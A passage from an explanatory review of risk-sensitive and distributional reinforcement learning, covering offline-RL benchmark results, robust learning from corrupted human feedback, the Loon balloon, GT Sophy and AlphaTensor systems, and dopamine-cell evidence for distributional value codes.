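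A separate problem with DSAC is that its risk measure also counts variation in the bonus for unpredictable actions. Moghimi and Ku suggest estimating the reward and the bonus separately. They also compared static and greedy versions of TD3 in a trading task, using an exponential spectral risk measure. The greedy version was more cautious and earned less on average, which fits the two-step gamble, where the greedy agent always takes the 4.

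The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the risk measure. In a simulation of HIV treatment, agents learned only from recorded data, then chose drug doses every 20 days for 1,000 days. TD3BC, a version of TD3 for recorded data, had a CVaR at level 0.1 of 37 with the ordinary goal and 44 with a static risk-sensitive goal. CODAC with a greedy risk measure reached 11. Switching TD3BC from the risk-sensitive goal to the ordinary one therefore removes only 7 of the 33 points between it and CODAC.

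### Learning from few bad outcomes

Static goals can also worsen the measure they are meant to improve. When Moghimi and Ku trained the Hopper robot from recorded data, the static goal lowered TD3BC's CVaR at 0.2 from 57 to 43. They suspect the cause is noise in the low quantiles, which the program estimates from few examples even though they influence its actions most. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 for ordinary TD3BC.

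Moghimi and Ku also used market data from 2005 to 2024 to train agents that divide money between American shares, gold and cash. They trained on the first 80% of the period and tested on the rest, in episodes of 63 trading days. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. In the test period, ordinary TD3BC had a mean of 100 and a CVaR (at level 0.2) of 1. An agent that gave 80% of the weight to CVaR had a mean of 85 and a CVaR of 31. An agent trained for CVaR alone had a CVaR of 33, but with a standard deviation of 41 across runs.

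This is a clear trade of average return for protection, but the test period covers only four years, or about 16 separate 63-day episodes. The worst fifth is therefore roughly three episodes. Using different starting dates gives more episodes, but these overlap and share the same market events.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs and the program infers the reward from their answers. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who reverses some of the answers. False answers can do particular harm in the tail, because an error about a run in the worst fifth can count five times as much towards CVaR at 0.2 as towards the mean. Their program therefore gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features of the reward, where one false answer could distort the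 inferred reward most.

The experiment used a simulated two-step task with nine options, 6,000 episodes and 20 answers reversed by an adversary. No people took part. Regret was the total CVaR lost relative to always following the best policy. With known transition probabilities, the weighted program's regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, depending on how the adversary chose its targets, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 without the weights. The weighted program did better in all ten trials of each attack. A program that ignored the adversary sometimes had even lower regret, but with 80 reversed answers its stated margins of error failed in every trial. All the programs planned for static CVaR in the same way, so the experiment tests the weights rather than the use of a stock.

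Moghimi and colleagues simulated an investor who could pay for one goal halfway through and a more expensive one at the end. Cautious agents chose safer portfolios and usually bought only one goal. When the later goal was worth twice as much, mean-maximising agents bought the early goal more often under hyperbolic discounting. The effect was weaker in cautious agents, which tended to buy a goal as soon as they could.

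Their largest experiment covered 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. It compared two programs that used hyperbolic discounting. One planned consistently from the start of the game, and the other restarted its discounting at every step. The consistent program did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Because the programs differed in how they treated time rather than risk, the simulated robots are still the hardest tasks on which these studies compare greedy and stock-based agents.

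## Deployed systems and recordings from animal brains

Three well-known systems that stored return distributions steered balloons, raced cars and searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. Their success is weak evidence about any single part, including the return distributions, because engineers who need a working system change many parts at once and keep whatever helps. In a benchmark, researchers can change one part of a program and hold the rest fixed.

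### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons could control only their altitude, by pumping air in or out, and drifted with the wind they found there. In *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a network in simulation to decide when to ascend, descend or stay. According to tkukurin's summary, *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (2020), the balloon earns a reward of 1 whenever it is within 50 km of its station, and the controller maximises the mean discounted total. The network estimated quantiles of the return for each action, as QR-DQN does, but the controller compared actions only by the means of those quantiles.

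In a 39-day controlled test over the Pacific Ocean, the learned controller outperformed Loon's previous one. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a learned algorithm took over the most complex task of the fleet's navigation system. The test shows that a controller trained in simulation can work in real winds. But it compared the learned controller only with a conventional one, so a network that learned only mean returns might have done just as well.

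Loon closed in 2021, according to Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies*. Its balloon navigation task remains available as a public benchmark, which Greaves and Castro (2022) introduced in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. Researchers can use it to compare distributional and ordinary controllers in simulated winds.

### A racing driver with 32 quantiles

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. It adjusts its speed and steering ten times a second. With a discount factor of 0.9896 per step, a reward ten seconds away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Its learning algorithm, QR-SAC, is a version of soft actor-critic in which the critic outputs 32 quantiles of the return instead of its mean.

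The code published with *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* trains GT Sophy's actor on the mean of the quantiles, so GT Sophy doesn't use the shape of the distribution to choose actions. Each training target takes all 32 quantiles from whichever of the two critics has the lower mean.

These quantiles only roughly describe the current policy's returns. Each target sums seven steps of reward from recorded driving, some of it by older policies, without correcting for the difference. The target also includes the bonus for unpredictable actions, but only at the last of the seven steps.

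The racing study, unlike the balloon test, includes an ablation of the distributional component. Wurman and colleagues trained time-trial agents for the Lago Maggiore track five times with the quantile critic and five times without it. Without the quantile critic, the agent was no faster than the best human driver. This is good evidence that the quantile critic helped in a system that competed against people.

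Comparison with the human record may exaggerate the effect, because people came closest to GT Sophy on the Maggiore track. In a time trial there in July 2021, the agent took 114.249 seconds and the professional driver Valerio Gallo took 114.466, so losing just over 0.2 seconds a lap, or 0.2%, would have put the agent behind him. The ablation also changed both the loss function and the information stored, so without a control like HL-Gauss, we can't tell which change mattered.

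The results against human drivers depended on much besides the quantile critic. A team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the October rematch by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers enlarged the network, improved the training regime, adjusted some inputs and rewards, and gave the agent better opponents to practise against. The quantile critic is not among the changes they list, so it can't explain the turnaround. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, Wurman stresses the importance of understanding the problem itself, since winning a race takes more than speed.

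Sony later added a version of GT Sophy to Gran Turismo 7 as an opponent. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues present a successor that drives from camera views and on-board sensors, without being given the exact positions of other cars.

### Looking for one excellent result

AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, uses part of the return distribution to make choices. It treats the search for a matrix multiplication method as a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication of two numbers to the method and subtracts one point from the score. The game ends when the method is complete, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest.

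AlphaTensor's neural network predicts quantiles of the final score from each position. During the search, AlphaTensor averages only the quantiles above 0.75. Suppose one position always leads to a method with 49 multiplications, while another leads to 47 a quarter of the time and 60 otherwise. The second position has a worse average, 56.75, but its best quarter of outcomes is better, so AlphaTensor ranks it higher.

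No move in this game has a random result, so the spread in scores comes from variation in AlphaTensor's own play. A high upper quantile means some ways of continuing are good, even if the program doesn't yet choose them reliably. Training fits the quantiles to the scores of finished games, without the distributional Bellman update, so AlphaTensor uses return distributions but not distributional dynamic programming.

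AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, down from the previous best of 49. This result alone doesn't show how much the preference for high quantiles contributed. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs and doesn't use a learned return distribution.

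### Dopamine cells with different expectations

Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. The standard theory holds that this signal is the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), and that all the cells share the same prediction V. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the predictions differ because some cells give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones.

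Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A cell that weighs good and bad surprises equally settles at a prediction of ½. A cell that gives good surprises three times the weight settles at ¾, because good surprises of ¼, counted three times, balance bad surprises of ¾. Statisticians call these balance points expectiles. They generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median, and a full set of them determines the distribution. The quantile learning rule is similar, except that the size of a surprise doesn't affect the size of the correction.

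Dabney and colleagues tested the idea on existing recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. Some of the 40 recorded cells switched from reduced to increased firing between the two smallest amounts, and others between the two largest. If all cells shared one prediction, they would switch at the same amount. After 5 microlitres, 13 cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. Switching points estimated from half of the data correlated at 0.58 with those from the other half, so measurement noise can't explain the differences.

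In the other task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic about the 50% odour, meaning they responded to it more as they did to the 90% odour, and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Random variation alone would produce about three such cells in total.

A more specific prediction is that cells with steeper responses to good surprises have higher switching points. The recordings matched this prediction across all the mice and within the one with the most recorded cells. A reward distribution reconstructed from the switching points and slopes also reproduced several peaks of the true one. This reconstruction pooled cells from all six mice, so it doesn't show that any one animal's cells encode the whole distribution.

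Changes in the animals' general expectations are unlikely to explain why some cells were more optimistic than others. Most of the cells came from different recording sessions, and a mouse may expect more on some days than on others. But the researchers used licking before the water arrived as a measure of expectation, and it was unrelated to how optimistic a cell was. Cells recorded simultaneously in one mouse also differed in optimism.

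### Other explanations for the differences

Cells could also have different switching points because the spread helps the brain register the current reward precisely, whether or not it also serves as a forecast. Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, worked out which population of cells would encode rewards most efficiently, and found that its midpoints are also spread over the range of rewards. Dopamine cells in mice and macaques match more detailed features of this efficient code too, such as steeper responses when the reward distribution is narrower.

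*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that cells weigh good and bad surprises differently because of normalisation, a common process by which neurons compress large inputs. If the details of this compression vary between cells, the imbalance between their responses to good and bad surprises varies too. This would supply a mechanism for the distributional theory rather than replace it.

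*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. Cells' value predictions varied and correlated with how they weighed good and bad surprises. The cells also differed consistently in how fast they learned from each, which is a more direct test of the proposed learning process than responses after training. According to the study, the theory doesn't explain all the differences between cells in this region.

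### Variance in the striatum

If dopamine cells carry the teaching signal for a distribution, another part of the brain should store that distribution. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for it in the striatum, the main target of dopamine cells. They trained mice to associate odours with no water, 4 microlitres, or an even chance of 2 or 6 microlitres. The last two rewards have the same mean but different variances. The mice licked equally in anticipation of both, so differences in movement or general preference are unlikely to explain differences in brain activity between them.

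Across 13,997 neurons in 12 mice, the pattern of activity distinguished the fixed reward from the variable one. Two odours signalled each reward, so a response to variance could be separated from a response to a particular smell. A classifier trained to tell an odour for the fixed reward from an odour for the variable one also did better than chance on the other pair. Fewer individual neurons tracked variance than responses to odours alone would predict, so the information was in the population as a whole.

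Before training, the researchers destroyed many of the dopamine cells that supply one side of the striatum in five mice. Activity on that side then distinguished fixed from variable rewards less well than activity on the other side, but it distinguished reward from no reward equally well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the normal representation of variance depends on dopamine.

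Lowet and colleagues modeled the two main types of striatal neuron, with D1 neurons mostly representing the upper part of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower part. Imaging of each type agreed with this. When the researchers used light to activate or silence one type, the changes in licking fitted the model better than most alternatives, though a quantile version did about as well as the expectile version. They published the final version of the study in *Nature* in 2025.

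The exact form of the code remains uncertain. *Striatal probabilistic population code*, the same group's earlier analysis of recordings from nine mice, found that a probabilistic population code fitted the activity better than quantiles or expectiles did. In such a code, the firing of many neurons together encodes the probabilities. A reward of 2 or 6 also differs from a sure 4 in its best and worst outcomes, so comparing the two can't by itself show which property of the distribution the neurons encode.

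### From single rewards to returns

In the mouse experiments of Dabney and Lowet, the amount of water did not depend on any choice the mouse made. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about planning, which requires comparing the consequences of different actions. The convergence proofs follow from the definition of the update and would hold even if no brain used it. Recordings could show whether an animal's predictions converge, but not whether they do so because the update is a contraction.

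Each trial also contained only one random reward, so the animals did not have to combine distributions over several steps. Combining them is harder with expectiles than with means. Suppose the reward of 0 or 1 comes one step later, and the brain stores its expectiles ¼, ½ and ¾. Treating these as three equally likely outcomes would give the earlier state a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.25. To avoid this error, the brain would have to work out which distribution has those expectiles before updating the earlier state.

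*A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning* (2021) argues that each unit would then need access to the states of the others, and that it is far from clear how a realistic circuit could provide this. It proposes a code that needs only local information.

Another way to avoid the problem is for each cell to learn only from its own next prediction. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* uses this rule to model mouse dopamine cells. But with several random rewards, the rule computes a nested measure instead of an expectile of the return. If the coin is tossed twice for a reward of 0 or 1 each time, without discounting, the cell that gives positive prediction errors three times the weight of negative ones predicts ¾ for each toss and 1½ in total. The corresponding expectile of the total is 4/3. The nested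 measure and the expectile agree in the study's simulated task, where the transitions are certain and only one reward is random.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* provides more direct evidence for the temporal-difference calculation itself. Its experiments stimulated D1 neurons while measuring dopamine release. The response had two opposite phases, as the formula predicts. A brief rise in value first increases γV(s′), which raises the error, and then V(s), which lowers it. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes the finding as support for the standard theory, which had come under scrutiny. However, dopamine release combines the output of many cells, so it doesn't show whether cells with different predictions each perform a separate calculation.

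Dopamine cells may also carry information that a return distribution leaves out. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 8.1 and a reward of 10 two steps later have the same return. Sousa (2024) proposes that dopamine cells help animals learn the joint distribution of a reward's size and timing, which would distinguish these two cases. An animal could then change how much it discounts delay without relearning everything. The supplement to the published study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, lists 43 identified cells from six animals, 29 of them from two of the animals.
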